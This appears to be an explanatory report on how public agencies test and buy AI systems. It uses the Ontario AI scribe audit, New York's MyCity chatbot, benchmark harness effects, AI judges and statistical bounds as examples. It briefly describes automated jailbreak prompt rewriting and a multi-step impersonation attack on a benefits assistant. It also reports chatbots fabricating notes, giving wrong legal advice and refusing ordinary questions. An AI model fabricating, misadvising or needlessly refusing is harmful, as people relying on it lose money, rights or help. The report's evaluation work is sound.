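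Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful because they help agencies and vendors start talking. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who does the review and what they check. One agency's privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone, and suggest agencies combine the forms with independent audits, trials in a closed environment or their own tests. This is a sensible use of a questionnaire, but the study did not measure whether such conversations led to safer purchases.

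All the interviewees worked with the coalition, and the researchers recruited some of them through existing contacts. Vendors that join a disclosure scheme are probably more open than those that don't, so other vendors' answers may be even less detailed.

### Demonstrations and prepared tests

Some buyers do not insist on the documents they have asked for. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, which turn doctor-patient conversations into medical notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 11 had submitted no outside audit report or security certification, and five had not submitted the threat and privacy assessments that the bidding rules required.

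Supply Ontario saw test results for the AI scribes. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) describes a test with two simulated conversations for each vendor. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported that nine of the 20 scribes invented content and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. The provincial auditors wrote that evaluators had noted inaccuracies in most of the approved systems, while Ars Technica reported inaccuracies in all 20.

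*If AI scribes were the test run*, an opinion article by doctors in Healthy Debate, says the agency accepted simulated recordings and required no live demonstrations. The auditors recommended live demonstrations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's (2026) account of a talk by Auditor General Shelley Spence. In a live session, doctors could interrupt the patient, change the subject or mumble a drug's name, and see what the scribe wrote.

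A demonstration shows only a few runs, usually under conditions the vendor has prepared. In New York, city auditors asked a municipal chatbot whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from its property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information on this. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. Officials who had seen only the second reply would have formed a much better impression of the product.

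At the benefits agency, a vendor would probably demonstrate the assistant with a polite claimant who has all the right documents. The officials would see that the assistant can update a record, but not whether it would refuse a request from the claimant's former husband. They could learn more by bringing their own requests, including some the assistant should refuse, and repeating each one several times. If they also gave every bidder's assistant the same requests and scored the replies by the same rule, they would have a small benchmark.

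Ontario's evaluators had already seen the errors, so a better demonstration might not have changed the outcome. How the agency weighted the scores mattered more. ClawdBytes' *Ontario auditors find doctors' AI note takers routinely blow basic facts* (2026), a secondhand account, gives the weights as 4% for the accuracy of the notes and 30% for a vendor's presence in Ontario. On those weights, a vendor that scored zero for accuracy would lose four points out of 100, while a perfectly accurate competitor with no presence in the province would lose 30.

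The auditors told Supply Ontario to give accuracy, bias and security more weight in future purchases and to set minimum passing thresholds for them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Supply Ontario fully accepted four of the five recommendations addressed to it and partly accepted the other. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* shows that the arrangement with the approved vendors runs until April 2028. These findings concern errors in testing before the scribes went on the approved list, and do not show how often the scribes have made mistakes with real patients.

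### Published scores

The test protocol can greatly change a published score, even though such a score seems more objective than a questionnaire or a demonstration. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of abstract, turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives the model's best scores as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

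The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward during a game, but it has to select what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The testers also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

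| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 percentage points with the Standard harness but had little effect with the Provider Adapter. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098.

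Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its own developer's tools. It plans to publish both scores and label them, but people often quote scores without such labels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure. Many reports then compared it with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW pointed out the error in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted having made it too. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

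OpenAI knew how much these features could change a result. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the harness retained its reasoning and compressed its conversations.

ARC-AGI-3 tests capability, but the harness and settings can change a safety score too. A more capable harness does not necessarily make a system safer. If the benefits assistant remembers earlier messages, it may recognise a caller it has already refused, but the same memory might also help a fraudster build up a false story over several messages. The agency should therefore ask which harness and settings produced a score, and whether they match the product on offer.

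Faulty test items can also distort a score. SWE-bench Verified, also a capability test, measures whether a model can fix problems in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 82 problems, or about one in six of the full benchmark, were therefore faulty. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. In another 2026 audit, it found many faulty tasks in a second coding test, SWE-bench Pro.

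A safety benchmark could contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose the benefits agency writes an item about appeals, but the answer key gives last year's deadline. An assistant that gives the current deadline would fail the item, while one with outdated information would pass. With many such items, the agency might choose the worse product. Even without faulty items, a small difference between two bidders may be due to chance.

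An otherwise sound test can also mislead buyers if its sample doesn't represent the people who will use the system. Ontario is introducing a Document Verification Service that uses facial recognition to check the identity of people who register for online government services. The province's Auditor General found that the vendor's test report relied on a sample that was too small and did not represent Ontario's population. Some groups may therefore face more rejections or delays than the vendor's results suggest.

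### Short pilots and free trials

A pilot comes closest to real service because actual users take part, but serious failures may be too rare to appear in a short one. Suppose the benefits agency runs a four-week pilot with 2,000 conversations, 100 of which involve a request to change a record. If the assistant makes an unauthorised change in 0.2% of such requests, about four out of five pilots of this size would show none. The agency could truthfully report no unauthorised changes in the pilot and then have about 100 in the first full year.

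The pilot might also miss errors that did occur. A claimant who hears the wrong appeal deadline has no reason to complain until she has missed the real one. By then the pilot may be over, and the vendor may have updated the product.

Free trials add another problem, because they can bypass the checks on paid purchases. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found that the cities buy AI through long-established procedures designed for all kinds of goods and services. These procedures include cost thresholds, so employees can acquire cheap or free AI without the usual accountability measures.

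Price is a poor guide to risk. If the benefits agency accepted a free three-month trial, the assistant could have the same access to claimants' files as the paid version. A threshold based on what the system can read or change would make more sense.

Some of the cities had begun to add questions about AI to their procedures, but Johnson and colleagues identified three continuing difficulties. Vendors know much more about their products than the cities do, cities struggle to demand more from vendors, and responsibility for a system is hard to divide after the purchase. Five of the seven cities also lacked the capacity to develop AI themselves. The researchers reached the cities through personal contacts, and the sample leaned towards large ones. Smaller cities may have even fewer staff who can question a vendor's claims. The study explains how AI can escape review, but not how often this happens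 across the country.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City kept a chatbot in what it called a beta test for more than two years. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation launched it in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, and outside contractors helped develop it.

The people responsible knew that wrong answers could do harm. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, who told a panel that government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time". A co-founder of Nuvalence, a contractor on the project, said that Kim's team worked through concerns but did not treat them as a reason to slow down.

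In 2024, reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot. It told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. It failed to give the correct minimum wage, and said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), city officials added warnings, corrected some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot accepted. In March 2025 they extended it to general questions about government services.

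The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), which covered the MyCity website more widely, found that the chatbot still answered identical questions inconsistently. Small changes in wording also affected its replies. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but a detailed one after the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change its reply. The auditors warned that this might disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

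The technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate from week to week. The auditors recalculated the figures for August 2025 and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had divided by the number of prompts recorded with a response, while the auditors divided by the number of questions people asked. If a service received 1,000,000 questions a year, 95% accuracy would leave 50,000 without a correct answer, and 84.8% would leave 152,000.

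The two sides disagreed similarly about complaints. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but left only 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. The auditors reported that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure covers only people who left a rating, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave one. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often the chatbot was wrong.

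It is hard to tell how well the office tested the chatbot before launch. The office gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which was not detailed enough to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The auditors recommended structured attacks on the chatbot to find its weaknesses, but the office rejected the recommendation and said it already carried out such tests. It had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing. The auditors did not draw a representative sample of conversations, so their results are limited too.

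Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and written on its page that the beta test had ended. A city law set a June deadline for creating a permanent Office of Algorithmic Accountability to check such systems, and the budget has money for six employees, but in July there was no sign that the office existed, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

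### What a better test would have caught

Many of the chatbot's known errors would have been easy to find before launch, but finding others would have required repeated tests. Some of the worst decisions in New York and Ontario had little to do with the quality of the test.

| What went wrong | Would a better test have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers about tips, cash and housing vouchers | Yes. City lawyers could have written test items from existing law |
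| Different answers to the same question | Yes, if the protocol required several runs of each item |
| No answer to ordinary questions | Yes, if the scoring rule counted a needless refusal as a failure |
| Poor answers to unusual wording | Partly. Testers could include spelling mistakes and learners' English, but not every variation |
| New errors after the city changed the chatbot's source material | Only if the city repeated the test |
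| Harmful answers to questions that nobody had foreseen | Not reliably |
| The city kept the chatbot online after reporters had exposed its errors | No. Officials already knew about them |
| Ontario approved scribes that had made errors in testing | No. Evaluators had seen the errors, but no minimum score for accuracy excluded the vendors |

Even a small test can reveal a problem. Canada's federal auditors put six questions to Charlie, the national tax agency's chatbot, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly, according to a committee transcript on openparliament.ca. Six questions are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the result gave members of Parliament good reason to ask why a specialised government tool did worse than general ones. A buyer could make the same comparison in an afternoon, before signing a contract.

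## Why is open-ended use hard to cover with a fixed test?

Even several thousand questions cannot represent everything that people will ask an open-ended system, although six were enough to show that Canada's tax chatbot had a problem. Nobody has a list of possible requests to sample from. How harmful an answer is depends on who asked and what happens next. Most answers are free text, so a person or another model has to judge them and may judge wrongly.

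### No list to sample from

The benefits agency has no complete list of the messages that claimants might send, so it cannot draw a random sample of them for a test. A pollster, by contrast, can pick names at random from the electoral register and, because the register lists everyone, learn something about the people who were not picked. Testers of a program that reads postcodes can do much the same with a store of old forms.

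As an invented example, suppose the assistant gets questions on 40 topics in 10 languages, from people with 12 different relationships to the claimant, such as carer, landlord or former husband. Suppose also that 25 life events can affect a claim. Taking one of each gives 120,000 combinations, so a 2,000-item test covers at most one in 60. If two life events happen at once, there are 300 possible pairs and 1.44 million combinations, more than the number of conversations the assistant has in a year.

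Real conversations are also untidy. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million conversations with a public chatbot, users often left out details the chatbot needed, switched languages or changed the subject halfway through. One asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed and then requested website code. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) argues that a test with one wording for each harm understates how much a model's safety depends on phrasing.

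*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of tasks, while 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Reuse can introduce a hidden bias. For example, examiners choose convenient numbers for an exam without calculators, so a model's score on that exam does not predict how it handles large numbers. The benefits agency would run the same risk if it took its test items from the tidy exercises it uses to train new clerks.

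Safety benchmarks concentrate on dangers that testers already know. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and sorted them by the kind of risk they cover:

| What the benchmark looks for | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with set triggers such as a fixed list of malicious prompts | 170 |
| New forms of a risk that testers already expect | 33 |
| Problems that other research has documented but safety testers tend to overlook | 5 |
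| Behaviour that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a statement of the risks they leave out. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative. They stopped adding benchmarks once new ones showed no new patterns, so the review does not cover every benchmark.

Some of the 33 benchmarks in the second row use software that keeps rewriting prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards. This finds failures that a fixed list would miss, but it is awkward for comparing vendors, because each product may face different attacks. The benefits agency could run such a search on similar products before it invites bids, then put the most revealing prompts into a fixed test for all bidders. That test would still cover only failures that someone had already found. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study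 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen and complex interactions, and that expert attackers may get around them.

#### Many questions, few subjects

A large number of questions does not guarantee wide coverage. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The code lists 13 capabilities and nine harmful tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should assess. A language model assigned each question to the categories it tested, and one question could count in several.

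| Category in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate, meaning to present false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Use of tools, including computers | 191 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |

Five of the 22 categories had no questions at all, and some of the larger totals overstate coverage. The model classified 9,502 questions as tests of whether an AI system can process several kinds of input, such as text and images, but most of these only describe a picture in words. Many questions counted under hallucination test only factual knowledge, so a wrong answer may reflect a gap in knowledge rather than a tendency to make things up.

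The paper concludes that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own as evidence for regulators, but six benchmarks cannot establish that for the whole field. Most of the six are general tests of knowledge or reasoning, and one of these, MMLU, supplied 59% of the questions. The researchers left out coding tests, and the sample also lacks a specialist biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic both use. The result is still a useful warning to buyers. The benefits assistant can do its worst damage with its tools, yet a vendor could truthfully report scores on almost 200,000 questions of which only about one in 1,000 concerned tool use.

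### The same words can do different harm

Suppose the assistant receives the message "When is her next payment?" The sender may be a carer with valid authority, a brother whose authority has lapsed, or a former partner who wants to know when she will have cash in the house. The assistant should answer only the carer, so a test item that contains just the message has no correct answer. Testers have to add the claimant's file, proof of the sender's identity and any earlier messages.

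Many benchmarks lack such context. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 relied on isolated exchanges of one message and one reply. Someone who wants to take over a claim can spread the attempt over several messages. He might first ask which documents prove that a person may act for a claimant, then ask how the agency checks them, and finally request a change of bank details. A test of single messages could pass the first two replies because it doesn't consider the rest of the conversation.

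Harm also depends on what happens after the conversation. If the assistant gives a claimant the wrong appeal deadline, she may notice the correct one in her decision letter and lose nothing, or she may trust the assistant and lose her right to appeal and months of income. The transcript is the same in both cases, so testers can score only the risk the answer created.

Most safety benchmarks do not measure how severe a failure is. Of the 210 safety benchmarks, 166 relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that passed or failed. A plain pass rate would count a disclosed address and a clumsy reply as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

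#### When a refusal stands in for safety

Many safety benchmarks report a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. This rate is easy to calculate, and it makes sense when someone asks for instructions to build a weapon, because declining is usually the safe response. Its construct validity in other cases depends on how closely refusing corresponds to preventing harm.

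In a benefits office, a response that a test scores as a refusal can still be harmful. A claimant whose payments have stopped may write that she cannot go on. If the assistant replies that it cannot discuss this, a scorer may record a safe refusal, although she needed a helpline number and a person to talk to. The assistant might also refuse a fraudster's request to change bank details but tell him exactly which two security questions he must answer. The scorer would again record a refusal, even though the reply helped the fraudster get closer to the money.

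Yu and colleagues describe safety benchmarking as a chain of proxies. Designers turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of scenarios, reduce the scenarios to model outputs, and reduce the outputs to a number. That number may change without a matching change in real-world harm. For example, a model whose toxicity score falls by half does not necessarily expose its users to half as much harm.

Other AI benchmarks share this weakness. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review stops at 2024, before many tests of agents existed.

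The researchers advise designers to define precisely what they measure, state what they exclude, and score the parts separately. For the benefits agency, this means using narrower scores instead of a single "safety score". Officials could argue for months about what makes an assistant safe, but they can agree fairly quickly on what counts as changing a record without valid authority. Testing for that one failure would support a narrower claim with much better evidence.

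### From refusal rates to real exposure

A refusal rate also ignores how often each kind of request occurs. A model that answers one in five dangerous requests may cause few problems if such requests are rare. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into a category. The result estimates the share of all requests that belong to that category and that the model does not refuse. The researchers applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model that Anthropic has long since replaced, so the figures only illustrate the method. They took the refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from WildChat.

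| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,504 |

The rate at which the model failed to refuse was about four times as high for sexual requests as for hateful ones. Sexual requests were also about 42 times as common, so the estimated exposure is 168 times as high.

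This table corrects an error that remains in the paper's latest version, where the main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. The printed row for violence has a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79%, which should give 0.15%, but the paper gives 1.15%. The prevalences are correct as printed, because *WildChat* confirms them and a longer comparison of models in the paper's appendix has the correct pairs. Swapping them would therefore be wrong, even though it would make the arithmetic work. The paper's text repeats the error by naming violence, instead of sexual content, as the category with the high exposure.

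Even with the right numbers, the formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the test prompts. That may not hold because benchmark designers write their prompts to be harmful, while an automatic filter selected the WildChat material, some of which may be mild. The prevalences also come from a single service. WildChat's creators warn that their chatbot was anonymous and may have attracted more toxic conversations than usual. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbots, the highest platform average for toxicity was nearly five times the lowest. The benefits agency would therefore have to measure its own prevalences.

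#### Adding severity

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't account for how bad each failure is. The benefits assistant example shows how much this can matter. The severity weights below are invented, like the other numbers.

| Failure | Relevant requests a year | Failure rate | Failures a year | Severity weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a rule | 600,000 | 1% | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
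| Unauthorised change to a record | 50,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Address given to someone with no right to it | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

By frequency alone, wrong answers are the main problem and disclosed addresses are negligible. With the weights applied, disclosures become the most serious of the three. If the agency lowered their weight from 1,000 to 200, disclosures would rank last. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about how many wrong answers are as bad as one disclosed address. The agency could avoid that judgement by setting a separate limit for each severity level instead of adding everything up.

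In the review, the researchers also extend the formula to money, for example by estimating what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized chatbot service. They multiplied a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of requests that try to get around safeguards (about 1%), the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year, and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $13,600 a year, which they round to $10,000. They rightly present this as a rough illustration, since doubling all five factors would make the result 32 times as high.

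A more careful example in the same paper concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots about their mental health. The researchers rated the quality of each reply instead of counting refusals, and took their severity levels from an established clinical scale. In scenarios about suicide attempts, they estimated a burden of potential harm about 14 times as high for an OpenAI model as for an Anthropic one. Both models gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases, and most of the difference arose because the researchers assumed that 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude. The comparison could help a regulator decide where to look first, but it is of little use to a buyer, because the number of claimants will be the same whichever product it chooses.

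### Judges that make mistakes

A program can check a dummy record, but it cannot easily score a reply such as "You probably have until the end of the month, but it may depend on when your letter arrived." A person can score it, but reading 10,000 replies at two minutes each would take 333 hours. Testers therefore often use another language model, called an AI judge, to score the replies.

An AI judge can agree with people on most responses and still produce a misleading score. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process speech, reports a human check of an AI judge's verdicts on 500 responses. The judge agreed with the human reviewers on 454, or 91%. It missed three of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe. In all 43 cases, the model had refused a request and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger.

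More than a third of those 500 responses were unsafe. In a test of the benefits assistant, unsafe replies should be far rarer, and false alarms would then far outnumber the real failures. The next table applies the same judge's error rates to two imaginary vendors with 10,000 trials each.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really unsafe | 20 (0.2%) | 100 (1%) |
| Unsafe replies that the judge flags | 20 | 98 |
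| Safe replies that the judge flags | 1,367 | 1,356 |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 13.9% | 14.5% |

Vendor B's assistant is five times as dangerous, but the two scores are almost the same. The agency could fix this by having clerks read every flagged reply, about 1,400 for each vendor instead of 10,000. That works only if the judge rarely misses an unsafe reply, because nobody would read the replies it passed.

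The agency would also have to test the judge to find out how often it misses unsafe replies. A representative sample of 200 replies from Vendor A would usually contain no unsafe replies, so it would show the judge's false alarms but not its misses. The agency should therefore also give the judge some replies that clerks have written to be unsafe.

The reliability of AI judges depends heavily on the material. They can do well on clear harms. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* compared an AI judge with one human annotator on 185 responses. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.92 on unsafe English responses and 0.82 on Chinese responses. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,442 human-checked samples from tests in which attackers try to defeat a model's safeguards, and found that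 AI judges were on average only slightly better than chance. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language tests, found that judges also differ in how they trade missed failures against false alarms, so changing the judge can change a product's score.

Benefits advice is probably among the harder material for AI judges to assess. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. Spotting a wrong appeal deadline requires knowledge of the rule, because the advice contains no alarming words.

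The agency also can't count on instructions to correct the judge. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI judges and found that they could learn from new information, but seldom changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. For example, the agency may have a rule that makes it a serious breach to tell a man the date of his sister's next payment. Telling him sounds harmless to most people, and a judge might excuse it even with the rule in its instructions.

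#### Answers that are neither safe nor harmful

Some replies are too muddled for a judge to classify as safe or harmful. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five well-known test suites on 26 small language models, which organisations often choose because they are cheap and can run on the organisations' own computers. In the open-ended suites, judges scored each response 0 if it was harmful, 1 if it was safe and 0.5 if it was ambiguous. Ambiguous verdicts were very common, especially for complicated prompts and badly written responses. A model could therefore avoid a harmful score because it was too incompetent to give a usable answer.

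How ambiguous responses are scored can decide which product wins. Suppose that out of 100 responses, one model gives 30 safe, 60 ambiguous and 10 harmful ones, and another gives 55, 15 and 30. If each safe response earns one point and each ambiguous response half a point, the second model wins by 62.5 to 60. If ambiguous responses count as safe, the first wins by 90 to 70. Shaik and colleagues found similarly large shifts in real results. On HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, one judge classified 55% of responses as ambiguous. Changing how those responses were scored moved models by an average of more than seven places in a ranking of 16. On a set of short and obvious safety questions, where only 6% of responses were ambiguous, the average movement was less than one place.

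A second AI judge agreed with the first on 75% of the HarmBench responses. The two directly contradicted each other, with one choosing "safe" and the other "harmful", on only 4%. Most disagreements were about whether a response was ambiguous.

These results apply to 26 models with at most four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some were old or had not been trained to follow instructions. Ambiguity was much lower among larger models. The benefits assistant would probably run on a larger model, but an agency that chose a small one to keep claimants' data in its own building should ask for the share of ambiguous verdicts as well as the average score.

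### Does a narrow use profile solve the problem?

Arguably, an agency needs to test only the requests it will actually receive, and a good use profile can describe those. Researchers have begun to build tests on this principle. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,066 questions and answers about UK government services, all based on text from the government's website. *MÖVE* (2026) is a benchmark for the German public sector.

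Tests of agents are further behind. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks with help from a language model. They looked for tests that split a process into connected tasks, use realistic work in realistic proportions, come from the public sector, and report cost and fairness as well as success. None met every criterion, but the result is less damning than it sounds because the criteria describe an ideal and ignore how hard it would be to build. Their point about whole processes is still valuable. Studies of Michigan's MiDAS and of the Dutch benefits scandal often found that attention had gone to the decision itself, with too little given to the steps before and after it. A profile of the benefits assistant should therefore include how it identifies a caller, reads a file and records what it has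 done.

The reply works best for the assistant's actions. Suppose its tools allow 12 kinds of change to a record. With the same 12 relations between caller and claimant, and authority that is valid, lapsed or absent, there are 432 combinations. A test with 2,000 items can cover each combination four times, and a program can check the dummy records afterwards without an AI judge. Sequences of several changes would soon make the number of combinations unmanageable, but the agency could allow only one change per conversation. Restricting the product in this way is often easier than expanding the test.

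Conversations are harder to limit to a fixed set of requests. Suppose the agency finds from its telephone records that 200 types of request account for 95% of calls, and it writes ten test items for each type. The assistant then handles a million conversations a year in the same proportions. If it gives seriously wrong advice in 0.1% of the 950,000 conversations that fall within those types, that makes 950 cases a year. If it gives seriously wrong advice in 2% of the other 50,000, that adds 1,000 cases, so more than half of the cases come from requests the test didn't cover.

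The agency could tell the assistant to forward unfamiliar requests to a clerk, and then test how reliably it does so. If it forwarded 90% of them, only about 100 of the 1,000 cases would remain. But the clerks would receive 45,000 extra conversations a year, or 180 every working day, and the agency would have to pay for the extra work.

Even familiar types of request vary a lot. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* notes that people's questions to government are often extremely specific to their own circumstances. A test with ten items on earnings will not include the case of a woman who left one job on Thursday, starts another next month and has a partner in hospital. An assistant may state the general rule on earnings correctly and still apply it wrongly to her.

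Telephone records are least useful for estimating fraud. The agency can count how many callers asked for a change of bank details, but not how many of them were impostors, because a successful impostor looks like a genuine claimant in the records. The earlier figure of 1,000 requests a year from people with no right to an address was a guess. If the true number were 10,000, the assistant would disclose 200 addresses a year instead of 20, with no change in its test score. Impostors will also switch approaches once they discover which one the assistant refuses, so the old records will describe fraud that people no longer attempt.

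## How much does a passed test show?

Suppose the benefits agency has good test items, scores them correctly, and finds no serious failure in 300 trials. An assistant that failed seriously in 1% of conversations would still have about a one in 20 chance of this result, and over a year it would fail seriously 10,000 times. A pass therefore puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, but after 300 trials that limit is still high.

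### The limit behind a clean result

If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1%, the chance for 300 trials is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, uses this formula to show that a robot with no failures in 20 trials might still fail 13.9% of the time. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that it takes 299 trials without a failure to bound the failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%. The table rounds these numbers and applies them to the benefits assistant.

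| Trials without a serious failure | 95% upper bound | Serious failures in 1,000,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Up to 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 100 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. The 95% means that if the agency used this method for many purchases, the true rate would lie above the bound in no more than 5% of them.

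The last column holds only if the trials are representative of all conversations. If all 300 trials are requests to change a record, the bound applies to the 50,000 such requests made each year, so there could be up to 500 unauthorised changes a year.

Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many trials. That is practical if a program can check dummy records, but much less so if clerks have to read the replies.

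A test with some failures also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The agency's earlier test, with 20 unauthorised changes in 10,000 trials (0.2%), implied 100 such changes a year. If the trials were independent, the upper bound is 0.29%, or about 145 a year.

A rule that allows no failures often rejects good products. An assistant that fails once in 30,000 trials on average has a third of the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in 10,000. Yet it would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only 37% of the time. The agency could instead run 92,000 trials and allow up to four failures. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 trials would still have less than a 5% chance of passing, but the safer one would pass about 80% of the time.

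#### Rare failures

A clean test result provides the least evidence about the rarest failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a clean result, and one that fails once in 2,000 has a 77% chance. After a clean result, an official who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, that probability would fall from 50% to about 7%.

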